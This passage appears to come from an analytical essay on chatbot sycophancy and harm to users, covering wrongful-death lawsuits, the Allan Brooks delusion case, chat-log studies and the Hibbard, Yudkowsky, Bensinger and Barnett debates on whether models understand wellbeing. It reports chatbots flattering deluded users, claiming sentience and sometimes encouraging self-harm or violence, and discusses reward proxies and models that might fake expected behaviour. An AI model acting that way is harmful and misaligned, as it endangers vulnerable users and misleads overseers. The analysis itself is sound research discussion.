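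Her parents' lawyers blame OpenAI's priorities. They point out that OpenAI's Model Spec makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule that users cannot override, while its guidance on regulated medical advice has lower authority, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains. On this argument, what the model understood hardly matters, because OpenAI could have given its medical guidance the same authority and did not.

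Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, and his father has joined the coordinated suits. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026), the father says that the words "eudaimonia" (the ancient Greek term for a life that goes well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. According to The San Francisco Focal, the lawsuit alleges that the chatbot acted as a philosophy mentor, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when the boy asked whether he should kill himself. If the allegation is true, ChatGPT could discuss wellbeing at length without applying the idea to the person it was talking to, even when his question made the danger plain.

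### Weeks of conversation

In May 2025, shortly after OpenAI withdrew the flattering update, Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT a simple question about the number pi. Brooks, a corporate recruiter from near Toronto, had no history of mental illness. Over the next three weeks and some 300 hours of conversation, he came to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. ChatGPT encouraged him to warn the authorities, and he did. He came out of the delusion after he put the theory to Google's Gemini, which replied that it was very unlikely to be true. Brooks has talked about his experience, and Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported it in the New York Times in August 2025.

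ChatGPT could have done better here without knowing any hidden medical facts, because the mathematics was written out where a sceptical reader could have checked it. Brooks also asked for a reality check more than fifty times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. He was asking for the truth, which complicates the idea that a flattering model gives users what they ask for. But someone who asks "am I crazy?" usually hopes to hear "no", and a model trained on approval may well have learned to give the answer the user hopes for. Brooks has since sued OpenAI, and his suit appears in the same coordination order as the Raines'.

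He also helped put researchers in touch with other people who had had similar experiences. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected the logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm, or whose families did. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the chatbot's model is known, it is mostly GPT-4o. The researchers drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a claim by the chatbot to be sentient, and had a language model apply them. The language model agreed with the majority of human raters on 77.9% of a sample of 560 judgements.

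By this count, 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages and ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5%. The figures for sycophancy are less reliable, because the paper gives more than 80% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 70% in another. Moore and colleagues' website summary uses the lower number. Both totals include replies that only restate what the user said to show understanding, as good counsellors often do.

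The researchers checked by hand 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot acknowledged the feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56.4%, but it encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After 82 messages about violence towards others, it discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. (One sentence in the paper gives 17% for encouragement, probably by confusing the two figures.) The same systems responded well to some explicit statements of danger and terribly to others. A model with no idea that suicide is bad for people would not behave like this, but one that applied the idea unreliably might.

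Conversations also ran longer after certain kinds of message. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. People who are already absorbed may both talk for longer and talk more about love, so this pattern is not necessarily evidence of a retention tactic like those of the companion apps.

Stanford University (2026), in its news report on the study, attributes part of the problem to models "programmed to please". That explanation can't be tested with the logs, because they include no comparison with a model that its developers trained differently. A second analysis of nearly the same material suggests that there was another cause as well. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, assumed that each delusional message makes later ones more likely for a time, and estimated how strong this effect was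 and how long it lasted. A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded quickly. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted longer. The largest accumulated effect was the chatbot's on itself. Its delusional messages made its own later ones more likely, with a half-life of about two and a half of its turns.

So a chatbot deep in one of these conversations may be following its own earlier replies as much as the user's wishes. This would be unsurprising, since language models are first trained to continue whatever text they are given. If so, a model could fail to act on the information it has about a user's wellbeing for reasons other than seeking approval.

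### Cause and frequency

Mehta and colleagues found that their statistical model fitted the logs much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user. This is evidence that the chatbots made the delusions worse, but not proof, because the method shows only that one side's messages help to predict the other's. If a user was becoming manic for unrelated reasons, the chatbot might have echoed each stage shortly before the next one appeared, without causing it. People built delusions around radio and television long before chatbots existed. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, because it would mean trying to make people delusional. It is similarly unclear what part chatbots played in the deaths. Adam Raine's parents and OpenAI disagree about what he would have done without ChatGPT, and it is impossible to tell from his chat history who is right. For milder outcomes, controlled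 trials can establish whether chatbots are the cause.

The cases are even weaker evidence of how common such harm is. People donate their logs or sue because something has gone badly wrong, and Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so their percentages describe what such conversations are like, not how often they occur. Nineteen logs and 33 lawsuits are very few compared with the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT every week, but most people who are harmed probably never sue or send their logs to a university. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have been harmful, and they mention OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis. Even an exact count of users in crisis would not separate people whom a chatbot had made worse from people who turned to one because they were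 already unwell.

Regulators and companies acted without waiting for better figures. In December 2025, 42 US state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Character.AI announced an end to open-ended role-play for users under 18. In August 2025, OpenAI promised changes to ChatGPT, including referrals to crisis services and human review when a user indicates a risk of physical harm. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI also promised to handle such cases with "care, transparency, and respect". Moore and colleagues want companies to go further by giving independent researchers anonymised records of harmful and borderline conversations, and by stopping general-purpose chatbots from claiming to be sentient or professing romantic or platonic attachment to users.

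## The view that the systems misunderstand wellbeing

A chatbot that praises someone for stopping their medication seems to misunderstand what is good for people. One explanation is that it learned from examples of good outcomes but picked up something that only resembles a good outcome. This worry predates chatbots and began with a proposal about smiling faces.

### Smiling faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed giving values to machines far more intelligent than people in order to make them safe. He thought that laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for fictional robots would always be ambiguous. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability into more powerful machines, so that human happiness reinforced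 whatever the machine had just done. Hibbard also wanted the machines to predict future happiness and consider health and wealth. He warned against maximizing a single number such as average happiness, because that might reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, asked in a draft book chapter whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) found this absurd because the machine would have to be intelligent enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

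Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* (2008) that any program can check whether two pictures differ, but deciding whether a new picture counts as a smile is hard because the training examples do not settle it. He tells a story, which he admits may be untrue, about a network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It passed a test on photographs that were not used in training, then did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so "tank" and "cloudy" fitted every example equally well.

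The problem is general. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2 to the power of 65,536 possible pictures. If a concept is any way of sorting those pictures into yes and no, the number of concepts is 2 to the power of *that* number. Each labelled picture rules out only half of the concepts that remain. The concept the machine learns depends on which kinds of pattern it tends to favour, and it may not be the one its makers intended.

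So the machine can detect the difference between molecular smileys and faces and still count the smileys as smiles, because nobody ever labelled one "no". In an email to Hibbard, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), Yudkowsky adds that nobody would be able to correct the machine in time, because it cannot make molecular smileys while it is weak and will be too powerful to correct by the time it can.

A machine trained to make people smile may go wrong in two ways. Its concept of a smile may be too broad, or the concept may be perfect but the training target wrong, because smiles are the wrong thing to reward. Yudkowsky illustrates the second error by granting Hibbard, for the sake of argument, a machine with a perfect concept of a smile, which then wires people's faces into permanent smiles.

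In 2004 Hibbard revised the plan so that people's agreement would keep updating the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, since the machine could then produce whatever resembled agreement. The revised plan is closer to how developers train chatbots, because it uses people's approval as the training signal.

Hibbard eventually gave up his proposal for a reason other than the smiley-face argument, which he considers moot. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he concedes that a machine rewarded for people's "long-term life satisfaction" could do well by making people easier to satisfy. OpenAI's promised target of "long-term user satisfaction" is rather similar, and a chatbot that taught its users to be content with praise might score well on it.

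### The argument applied to chatbots

Unlike Hibbard's machine, a chat model has processed an enormous amount of writing about happiness before anyone rewards it for anything. It does not have to build its idea of a good outcome from labelled examples alone. The most plausible modern version of the argument accepts this. It holds that the network enters post-training with many ideas of a good outcome, including a psychiatrist's and that of a stranger cheering on a forum, and that feedback selects the one that guides its replies. The argument then runs as follows:

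1. Feedback shapes the model's working idea of a good outcome, meaning the idea that guides its replies.
2. The feedback records approval.
3. Approval and wellbeing agree in most training cases.
4. Where they agree, the feedback gives the model no reason to learn wellbeing rather than approval. Where they conflict, it favours approval.
5. So the idea that the model learns may be approval, and this will differ from wellbeing in unusual cases.

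Premise 3 is plausible for most of what people ask assistants to do. Someone who wants a spreadsheet formula fixed is both pleased and better off when it works. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls for developers to offer a mode trained for long-term wellbeing, but accepts that immediate preference is a reasonable target for coding and summarizing. This overlap between what pleases users and what benefits them would also help explain why a developer might not notice the substitution.

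Under Premise 4, a chat model is in a worse position than the tank network. Clouds and tanks fitted the Army's photographs equally well, so the network could have learned to detect tanks by luck. But if a rater prefers praise to an awkward question about a psychiatrist, the label the chat model learns from marks praise as the better reply.

The second premise is too strong, because OpenAI combines approval with other reward signals and has not published the weights that determine whether approval dominates.

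The first premise has a bigger gap. Feedback can change the replies users see without changing the model's idea of what is good for them, as Chai's engagement reward did. The argument therefore shows how a model could come to have the wrong idea, but not that any model does.

### Warmth and endorsement

Two position papers from 2026 describe sycophancy in ways that suggest a misunderstanding. Anderson and colleagues claim that when raters reward affirmation, models learn to "conflate empathic support with epistemic or normative endorsement". You can tell someone who fears their neighbours are spying on them that this sounds terrifying without agreeing that it is happening. A model rewarded for offering comfort and agreement together might not learn that it can offer comfort without agreeing. Anderson and colleagues cite press reports of delusional spirals in which relatives who read the conversations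 said the user had come to treat ordinary supportive language as part of the evidence for the delusion.

Anderson and colleagues infer from how developers train models, and from how the conversations went, that the models conflate comfort with agreement, but they do not test this. A model that could not distinguish the two would write much the same replies as one that could but had learned that both earn rewards. Anderson and colleagues say that human flourishing "goes unmodeled", which fits a model that lacks the concept, but also that product-level fixes will conflict with "the model's incentives", which sounds more like a model with a different goal.

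Li and colleagues call sycophancy a "boundary failure" between social warmth and honesty. In one of their examples, a user says that their advisor is overreacting and that the introduction to their paper is already clear enough for a top conference. One friendly reply praises the introduction but suggests checking whether it motivates the problem. Another is also friendly but omits this caveat, which the user needs. It agrees that the advisor is too cautious and advises against spending much time on revisions.

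Li and colleagues attribute this to competing objectives, with rapport coming to outweigh the others. A model might identify the boundary exactly and still cross it because doing so is rewarded, though it could also be failing to find the boundary.

Their small pilot study still gives the misunderstanding view some support. Three annotators applied written guidelines, which included the definition, to 48 items. Their agreement was 0.72 on whether a reply had damaged honesty in the relevant sense, but only 0.46 on whether the user had given a cue for the model to follow, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Raters who simply choose the reply they prefer, without such guidelines, give a model much less information about where warmth should stop, so the model's existing tendencies determine where it does.

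### How much of the concept could be wrong

The claim that chatbots misunderstand wellbeing is hard to believe of recent models if it means that they have the whole concept wrong, for instance that they equate a good life with a pleased customer. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The model also valued several features of a life about as much as people did.

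Comparing GPT-5.4 with another person makes the model look a little better than it is. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first of two lives. Two people chosen at random will then agree 58% of the time, while a model that always gives the popular answer will agree with 70% of people. GPT-5.4 could therefore agree with people more often than another person does just by predicting the majority preference. But a model that confused wellbeing with approval would probably fail to predict even the majority preference. The result does not show that the GPT-4o of April 2025, a much older model, understood wellbeing.

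A more modest claim is that models get ordinary cases right but misjudge unusual ones, especially people whose lives the training text rarely describes. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this. The researchers took 1,000 respondents from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey and summarised each person's answers about income, health, marriage, perceived freedom and other matters in a short profile. Four models then estimated each person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Their average errors ranged from 1.57 to 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary statistical regression. The regression had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to other respondents' satisfaction scores, which the language models did not have.

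All the methods did worst with the least satisfied people, and the language models did especially badly with them. The models gave too little weight to income and to people's sense of freedom, and most of them gave too much to education. They also understated the differences between countries. After adjustment for individual circumstances, national averages in the survey ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, but the models put most countries within half a point of the United States. They tended to underestimate the satisfaction that Mexicans and Colombians reported, and to overestimate that of Ethiopians and Zimbabweans. Errors were generally larger in countries with lower incomes and less internet access.

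Nobody in this study asked for praise, so flattery can't explain the errors. A news report from the University of Kentucky describes a related bias, found in an audit of 20.3 million ChatGPT queries. When asked to compare places, ChatGPT tended to choose richer regions as "happier" and was far more likely to put large areas of Africa and parts of Latin America at the bottom.

In the preprint *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that the models they tested rely on associations between words and lack conceptual understanding. They gave the models fabricated research papers claiming that one invented habit, such as listening to unicorn voices, raised life satisfaction and that another, such as having a dinosaur companion, lowered it. They then asked the models to estimate the life satisfaction of people with habits whose wording fell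 between the two, such as detecting whispers from fairy friends or keeping an ancient dragon as a pet. Three of the models gave gradually lower estimates as the wording moved from the first habit toward the second, and the trend reversed when the researchers swapped the two findings. Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimates changed much less, and the change was not statistically significant.

This does not show that the models lack a concept of wellbeing. A sensible person who believed the papers and had no other evidence would also guess that dragon owners fare much like dinosaur owners.

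Another experiment in the study suggests that the models lacked facts. The researchers told Claude that average life satisfaction is usually lower in sub-Saharan Africa than in most other regions. Claude's errors for sub-Saharan countries then shrank substantially, but its estimates for Latin America also changed unintentionally.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also did not show a link to flattery. They tested how well older and mostly small models predict people's survey answers, and did not examine how the models advise anyone. A model could misjudge how satisfied an Ethiopian user is and still correctly identify that she should not stop taking her epilepsy medicine.

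The mildest version of the view is that the model has a sound idea of wellbeing but fails to detect a crisis that builds up slowly. Anderson and colleagues imagine a user who keeps asking about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer on any one evening. After several weeks of the same answer, the user may have put off looking honestly at the relationship, even though no single reply was wrong. The families of people harmed by chatbots likewise describe weeks of growing reliance, lost sleep and withdrawal from others, and rarely one disastrous reply.

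Missing harm that builds up over many evenings is an error of detection, but it also gives some support to the view that the systems misunderstand wellbeing, because a system that can assess only one evening at a time arguably has a concept of something other than wellbeing. In many of the known cases, however, the warning signs were not subtle. In one that Anderson and colleagues take from the press, the user explicitly asked for sanity checks and admitted to mounting stress, and the chatbot carried on as before.

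### The objection that models know the answer

Most people who reject the misunderstanding view do so because models describe the harm correctly when asked. A chatbot asked whether it is safe to stop lithium suddenly after two stays in hospital will probably say no. Researchers have tested such knowledge more carefully. Yudkowsky himself, with Nate Soares, has since argued that a machine could understand what people want and still pursue something else. If a model can explain why it is dangerous to applaud a user's decision, it seems odd to say that it misunderstands what is good for the user.

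A defender of the view can reply that reciting a rule is weak evidence that a system has the concept needed to guide its replies. Many leaflets warn against stopping lithium without seeing a doctor, and a system trained to predict text can reproduce the warning without being able to apply it. The life-satisfaction study gives this reply some support, because the models correctly predicted that unemployment and poor health lower satisfaction but exaggerated the size of the effects. Good advice often depends on the size of such effects. A user whose tablets blunt their thinking needs someone who can weigh that against the risk of a relapse, which takes more than knowing that both are bad.

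The reply that models are only reciting works well against textbook questions but less well against the results of Abdel Haq and colleagues, because standard advice doesn't explain which of two life stories to prefer. If a model condemned its own earlier praise in a new conversation about an unfamiliar case, and gave good reasons, it would be stubborn to call that recitation.

The defender could then say that the model makes these judgements with one idea of wellbeing and writes its replies with another. This position is coherent, and it matches Yudkowsky's example of a machine that registers that a smiley is not a face but still counts it as a smile. But it concedes that the model can classify good and bad outcomes correctly. The remaining disagreement is over whether a mistaken idea of wellbeing guides the replies, or whether the model has learned to please and its idea of wellbeing plays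 no part. This disagreement is not just about words, because the two descriptions lead to different predictions.

### What the view predicts

Suppose a developer instructs a model to do whatever is best for the user, whether or not the user will like it. If the model equates what is best with what the user approves of, the instruction should not help much, because the model will apply the same mistaken idea and keep flattering the user. If the model has an accurate idea of what is good for the user but has learned to please, its responses should improve noticeably.

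The mistake should also appear when the person affected will never see the reply. A user might ask which of two care homes would suit an elderly aunt, one where the staff agree with everything she says and another where they get her out walking even though she grumbles. If the user shows no preference, a model that only produces whatever pleases the user has no reason to favour the first home. But a model that equates approval with what is good for people should recommend the first home, because the aunt would approve of it.

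If a model's concept of wellbeing is wrong only in unusual cases, its advice should be worst for people whose lives it estimates inaccurately, even when they do not ask for praise. The advice should improve when the developer supplies facts about how such people live.

If the model only fails to detect slow crises, it should do better when a researcher gives it a one-page summary of three weeks of messages. But a summary would also remove the model's earlier replies, which did much to sustain the delusions in the logs of delusional conversations. A fairer test would keep the whole conversation and mark the warning signs.

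## The view that the systems understand and are trained to please

A rival view is that a flattering chatbot understands what is good for its users but writes its replies by some other standard. Yudkowsky, who once worried that an AI might fill the galaxy with smileys, holds a version of this view. In 2025, he and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger that AI will wipe out humanity. In *AI-Induced Psychosis*, a page they wrote that August for the book's online supplement, they treat chatbots that encouraged delusions as a small early example of what worries them.

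### John and his friends

Yudkowsky and Soares collect cases from the press. A woman whose schizophrenia had been stable went into crisis after ChatGPT convinced her that she had been misdiagnosed and should stop her medicine. ChatGPT told a mechanic, who had been using it for troubleshooting and translation, that he was "the spark bearer" and had brought it to life. Yudkowsky and Soares call the harm tragic, but they are more interested in how chatbots seem to understand that they shouldn't do this. ChatGPT and Claude readily agree that they should not drive anyone towards psychosis, and can explain how to avoid it. Yet when a conversation drifts into grandiose ideas and impossible technology, ChatGPT tells the user that they are brilliant and carries on.

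They compare this with a man called John. He agrees that it is bad to inflame psychosis, even in people prone to it, and that telling such people they are geniuses on the verge of great secrets inflames it. But when he talks to friends close to psychosis, he flatters them heavily and often tells them exactly that.

John behaves badly whether or not his friends would have broken down without him, and the same is true of a chatbot. A sceptic could object that ChatGPT merely happened to be there when its users had breakdowns. It was approaching 200 million daily users at the time, and about 3% of people have a psychotic episode at some point in their lives, so some six million of those users would have one even if chatbots did not exist. The example is a good reply to this objection because it does not depend on what caused any particular breakdown, which chat logs and lawsuits have not settled.

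Spelled out, the inference has six steps:

1. A chatbot affirms that it is wrong to feed a delusion and can describe how to avoid doing so.
2. So it understands the rule, at least well enough to state and explain it.
3. It breaks the rule when it talks to a deluded user.
4. So understanding what is good does not by itself make a system do it, and something else steers the replies.
5. The developers did not intend this, and for months they failed to stop it.
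6. So it would be reckless to give such a system great power, however helpful it usually is.

The claim about power depends on how closely chatbots resemble future machines, but whether chatbots misread wellbeing depends on the first four steps. The John example leaves a gap in those steps because Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that John's friends are close to psychosis but never say whether he can tell. He may be acting against what he knows, or he may have sound principles but be bad at recognizing when they apply. Yudkowsky and Soares would refuse him power either way, so the omission doesn't weaken their conclusion, but it leaves open whether a chatbot that flatters a deluded user has recognized the delusion.

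Their best evidence comes from the case of Allan Brooks, whose mathematical theory Google's Gemini dismissed at first sight. New York Times journalists then tested whether Gemini could also slip into encouraging delusions, and it did. Since Gemini could evidently recognize a baseless theory when it was not already part of the conversation, it is hard to explain its behavior in the test by a lack of the relevant concept. Gemini might still have failed to notice the problem, though, because a wild claim may stand out less after a hundred pages in which both sides have treated it as true.

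### The genie that knows

The idea behind John is older than chatbots. Rob Bensinger, who later worked at MIRI, argued in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", that a superintelligent machine could understand its makers' wishes without acting on them. He was answering the many people who react to stories about AI disasters as Hibbard did to the smileys, by saying that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would surely understand what we meant. Bensinger agreed that it would, perhaps better than its makers did. But they would have written its goals earlier, when they understood human values imperfectly, and it would keep acting on those goals even after it understood the values fully. MIRI's researchers made a similar point with contraception. People know that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but they don't conclude that they should give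 up the pill.

The title of Bensinger's essay can mislead. Matthew Barnett points out in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that the genie does care about something. It pursues the goal its makers gave it too literally, and is indifferent only to what they meant.

On this reading, the essay fits sycophancy closely. OpenAI added a reward for replies that users liked, presumably because people tend to like replies that help them. A model in the genie's position could know that a thumbs-up was supposed to indicate a helpful reply and still write whatever gets one. Training has made well-rated replies more likely, even if the model is not literally aiming at ratings, and knowing why OpenAI collected the ratings does not undo that.

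### What GPT-4 changed

Ten years after Bensinger's essay, GPT-4 could answer most everyday moral questions sensibly, and Barnett thought this should make people at MIRI more hopeful. He was not accusing them of having predicted that AI would fail to understand human values, though many readers took him that way despite his pleas. His argument is about what he calls value identification, the problem of producing an explicit function that judges how good any outcome is about as accurately as an ordinary person would. A machine might understand human values without giving anyone such a function, because it might lie about its judgements or withhold them, but GPT-4 states its judgements openly. Barnett concluded that developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as an adequate "human value function".

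Barnett had some grounds for thinking that MIRI once expected this to be hard. In Yudkowsky's early essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, you ask a wish-granting device called the Outcome Pump to get your mother away from the centre of a burning building, but forget to say that you want her alive. The device has a button to press if you regret your wish, and it tries to ensure that nobody ever presses it. In one version, a burning beam crushes you just as you reach for the button. A developer who rewards a chatbot for avoiding the thumbs-down may face a similar problem. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the example of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because Mickey's instruction to fill a cauldron left out nearly everything else he cared about. Barnett reads such stories as warnings that it is hard to specify what we want, which is a separate difficulty from getting a machine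 to adopt it as a goal.

MIRI replied that understanding had never been in doubt. Soares had written elsewhere that an AI could of course read Wikipedia, observe some humans and work out what they value, but "the hard bit is in making it care". Yudkowsky told Barnett that the story about the wish was meant to show how much a machine's preferences have to include, and that he had never doubted a superintelligence could predict something as simple as what people will give a thumbs-up. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected an AI to use language as well as GPT-4 does so early.

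Bensinger also argued that caring should be harder to produce than understanding. Training corrects a system's false beliefs because they keep causing mistakes, but a system with accurate beliefs and bad goals can still do well on most of its tests. The problem may be worse with sycophancy, because when raters prefer praise, training corrects the model for not flattering them.

The exchange persuaded few people on either side. Seth Herd, who later reviewed Barnett's post, called it extremely important but badly executed, and complained that the discussion had made no progress. Another reviewer defended Barnett's history, saying that people in the same circle knew in 2007 that a superintelligence could work out human values, but that this didn't help them because they expected it to kill everyone. A system that supplies approximate human values on request without killing anyone was therefore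 new, even to people who had never doubted that machines could understand those values.

### One diagnosis and two lessons

The positions Barnett and Yudkowsky took in 2023 apply to flattery, though neither was writing about it. Suppose a chatbot praises a user for stopping their tablets, then condemns that praise when a researcher shows it the transcript. Barnett and Yudkowsky could agree that the model can judge what is good for this user, and that its reply did not follow that judgement.

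On Barnett's argument, this is encouraging. A developer who could previously measure only approval can now use the model's own judgment, given when nobody is asking it for support, as a substitute for measuring wellbeing. The developer could have the model compare the applauding reply with one that asks about the psychiatrist, and reward whichever it judges better for the user, without waiting six weeks to see who relapses.

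Yudkowsky and Soares see the same transcript as a bad sign, because the model was able to judge correctly all along and still applauded. They think training gives a system "brittle proxies" for the goal its developers intended. If so, rewarding the model's verdicts would teach it to write replies that pass inspection. It might learn to ask about the psychiatrist in one sentence and then applaud as before.

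These lessons conflict less than they seem to. Barnett says that a good value function would not solve the problem of getting an AI to care about what the function measures, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to make AI-induced psychosis rarer. They are much more pessimistic than Barnett about whether methods that work on today's chatbots will keep working on far more capable machines, and evidence about present flattery can't settle that disagreement. For chatbots, it matters more how well a model's verdicts hold up when developers train a second system to please it. A model that judges replies well when consulted may judge them less well during that training.

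A year later, Barnett restated his case in a form that fits sycophancy less well. He now stressed that language models usually do what the user means, unlike the machines in older stories, which took every instruction literally. But a user who says they have stopped taking their tablets and would like some support does want support, and a model that does what they mean will applaud the decision. A model can therefore be very good at doing what people mean while being bad at doing what is good for them. Brooks's case raises a different problem for Barnett, because Brooks kept asking for a reality check and got reassurance.

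### What affirming a rule shows

When someone says that it is wrong to flatter people who are close to psychosis, we take this as evidence of what they believe, because we assume they are sincere. A chatbot might say the same thing because training on approval has made it likely to give each person the answer they would like, and users who ask whether it is wrong to encourage delusions nearly always hope to hear "yes". The same tendency could also explain why it flatters users.

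If so, the chatbot is more consistent than John, but this does not show that it lacks knowledge. To tell a sensible questioner what they want to hear about psychosis, a model needs some grasp of what sensible people think about it. Vague agreement takes little knowledge. It would be much stronger evidence if the model could pick out the message at which a strange conversation turned dangerous, or explain why one reassuring sentence did more damage than another. A model that can do this has information that could have improved its reply.

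Yudkowsky and Soares put "understand" in quotation marks, meaning only that models will affirm the rules and can describe how to follow them. That is enough to show that stating a rule does not guarantee following it. To show that a chatbot knew better in a particular conversation, they would need evidence that it was using its understanding at the time, such as internal signs that the model registers an error while making it.

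### Whether knowing and caring come apart

The word "care" is harder to apply to a chatbot than "know". Bensinger's genie was an imaginary machine with separate parts, and Soares similarly separated the specification of an AI's objective from the process that pursues it in his talk. Such a machine would know about human values without caring about them if the values appeared in its picture of the world but not in its objective. A chat model has no separate component where a developer could look up the objective. A single network produces both the lecture on psychosis and the flattery, and training has shaped both.

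The distinction may still make sense for chatbots. We could say that a model cares about a user's wellbeing to the extent that the concept of wellbeing guides its replies, even when the user would prefer to hear something else. Caring in this sense doesn't require feelings and is probably a matter of degree.

By this standard, Yudkowsky and Soares overstate their case when they write that the AI knows better and "just doesn't care". In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to help far more often than they encouraged it. Any encouragement would be dreadful in a counsellor, but this pattern does not look like indifference. The helpful replies may have been only scripts that developers trained into the models, but the flattery is a trained habit too, and it is not obvious why only the flattery should reveal what a model really cares about.

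### Alien drives or ordinary rewards

On this view, models understand what is good for people and have learned to please them. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and call chatbots "weird, alien entities animated by weird, alien drives" that have little to do with what their operators intend.

Approval rewards explain much of the same behaviour without any alien drives. The lesson that Yudkowsky and Soares draw, "you don't get what you train for", even seems backwards here. OpenAI trained for the wrong thing by rewarding replies that users liked, and it got those replies. This is much closer to the genie of 2013, which pursued its goal too faithfully.

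OpenAI had also asked for some of this behaviour explicitly. According to the text that Simon Willison publicized, OpenAI used the system prompt of 25 April 2025 to tell ChatGPT to "match the user's vibe". With that instruction, someone who writes like a prophet may get a reply in the same style. By 28 April OpenAI had replaced it with an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", but Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT began in May, so the old wording can't have been the only cause.

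Training to please could also explain the odder details, though alien drives might seem to explain them better. ChatGPT told the mechanic that he was fighting in a war between darkness and light and had access to ancient archives and the blueprints for teleporters. Raters probably never rewarded claims about teleporters, but they didn't need to. The model presumably first learned from text that included plenty of science fiction and occult writing. If it then learned to agree with people and make them feel important, a conversation that began with a hint of mystery could gradually lead to claims like these. Mehta and colleagues found that delusional messages from a chatbot made further delusional messages from it more likely, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

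Yudkowsky and Soares themselves report that the behaviour shows no sign of a plan. They note that if ChatGPT has a hedge fund manager under its influence, it does not persuade him to pay vulnerable people to chat with it more. A tendency that appears with a receptive user and goes no further is about what one would expect from a trained habit. Calling it a drive suggests that it would persist in a more powerful system and lead that system to plan. The chatbot cases offer little evidence for or against this.

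They also make a more modest point about weirdness, warning against hoping that a system trained to sound like a kind person will have a kind person's motives. Most people who could explain why they were hurting a friend would feel some pull to stop, and Brooks's case suggests that ChatGPT had no reliable equivalent. The warning is fair, but it requires only that a human motive was missing or weak, not that an alien one had replaced it.

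### How the explanations could be tested

If models understand what is good for users but have learned to please them, more capable models should judge wellbeing more accurately but may not flatter less. If models instead misunderstand wellbeing, greater capability should improve both their judgement and their conduct.

If this view is right, flattery should also follow the user's taste. Someone who plainly enjoys savage criticism should get more of it than their work deserves, because that pleases them. A model with a drive towards praise or grandeur for its own sake would praise this user too.

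Yudkowsky and Soares predict that companies will suppress the visible symptoms but that new ones will keep appearing, at least until AIs are smart enough to fake the behaviour that engineers look for. But approval rewards alone could produce the same pattern. If a developer penalizes obvious compliments but keeps rewarding replies that users like, flattery will probably return in forms that the penalty does not cover. Retraining without the approval reward would be a better test, because if the reward was the cause, both subtle and obvious flattery should fall. Strange drives would be a more plausible explanation if new oddities appeared that no reward had favoured.

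They add that they would not be surprised if the problem were mostly solved, but that this would not mean its source had gone. So they count a failed fix as evidence for their view but would not count a successful one against it, which makes their claim about drives hard to test on chatbots. Barnett's argument is easier to test. If a model's judgement adequately measures what is good for people, training replies on it should produce advice that clinicians also endorse, including for patients unlike any in the training data. If the replies improved only by the model's own marks, training would have taught chatbots to satisfy that judgement, much as they learn to please users.

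## Views on which the model misread nothing

Some people think that a chatbot that praises a user for stopping their medication hasn't misread what is good for that user. They say that the company set a bad target and the model met it, that users wanted praise and got it, or that the model was never judging anyone's wellbeing and so cannot have misjudged it. Each view fits some of the known cases well and others badly.

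### The company set the wrong target

A flattering chatbot may be like a bathroom scale set to read three kilos light. The scale has not misunderstood weight; whoever set it made a mistake or wanted to please the people who stand on it. OpenAI rewarded replies that users liked, and got more of those replies. Chai's companion app is a clearer example, because its engagement reward chose among the chat model's replies without changing the model. If a clingy reply reached someone who wanted to go to bed, the decision that mattered was Chai's choice of what to score.

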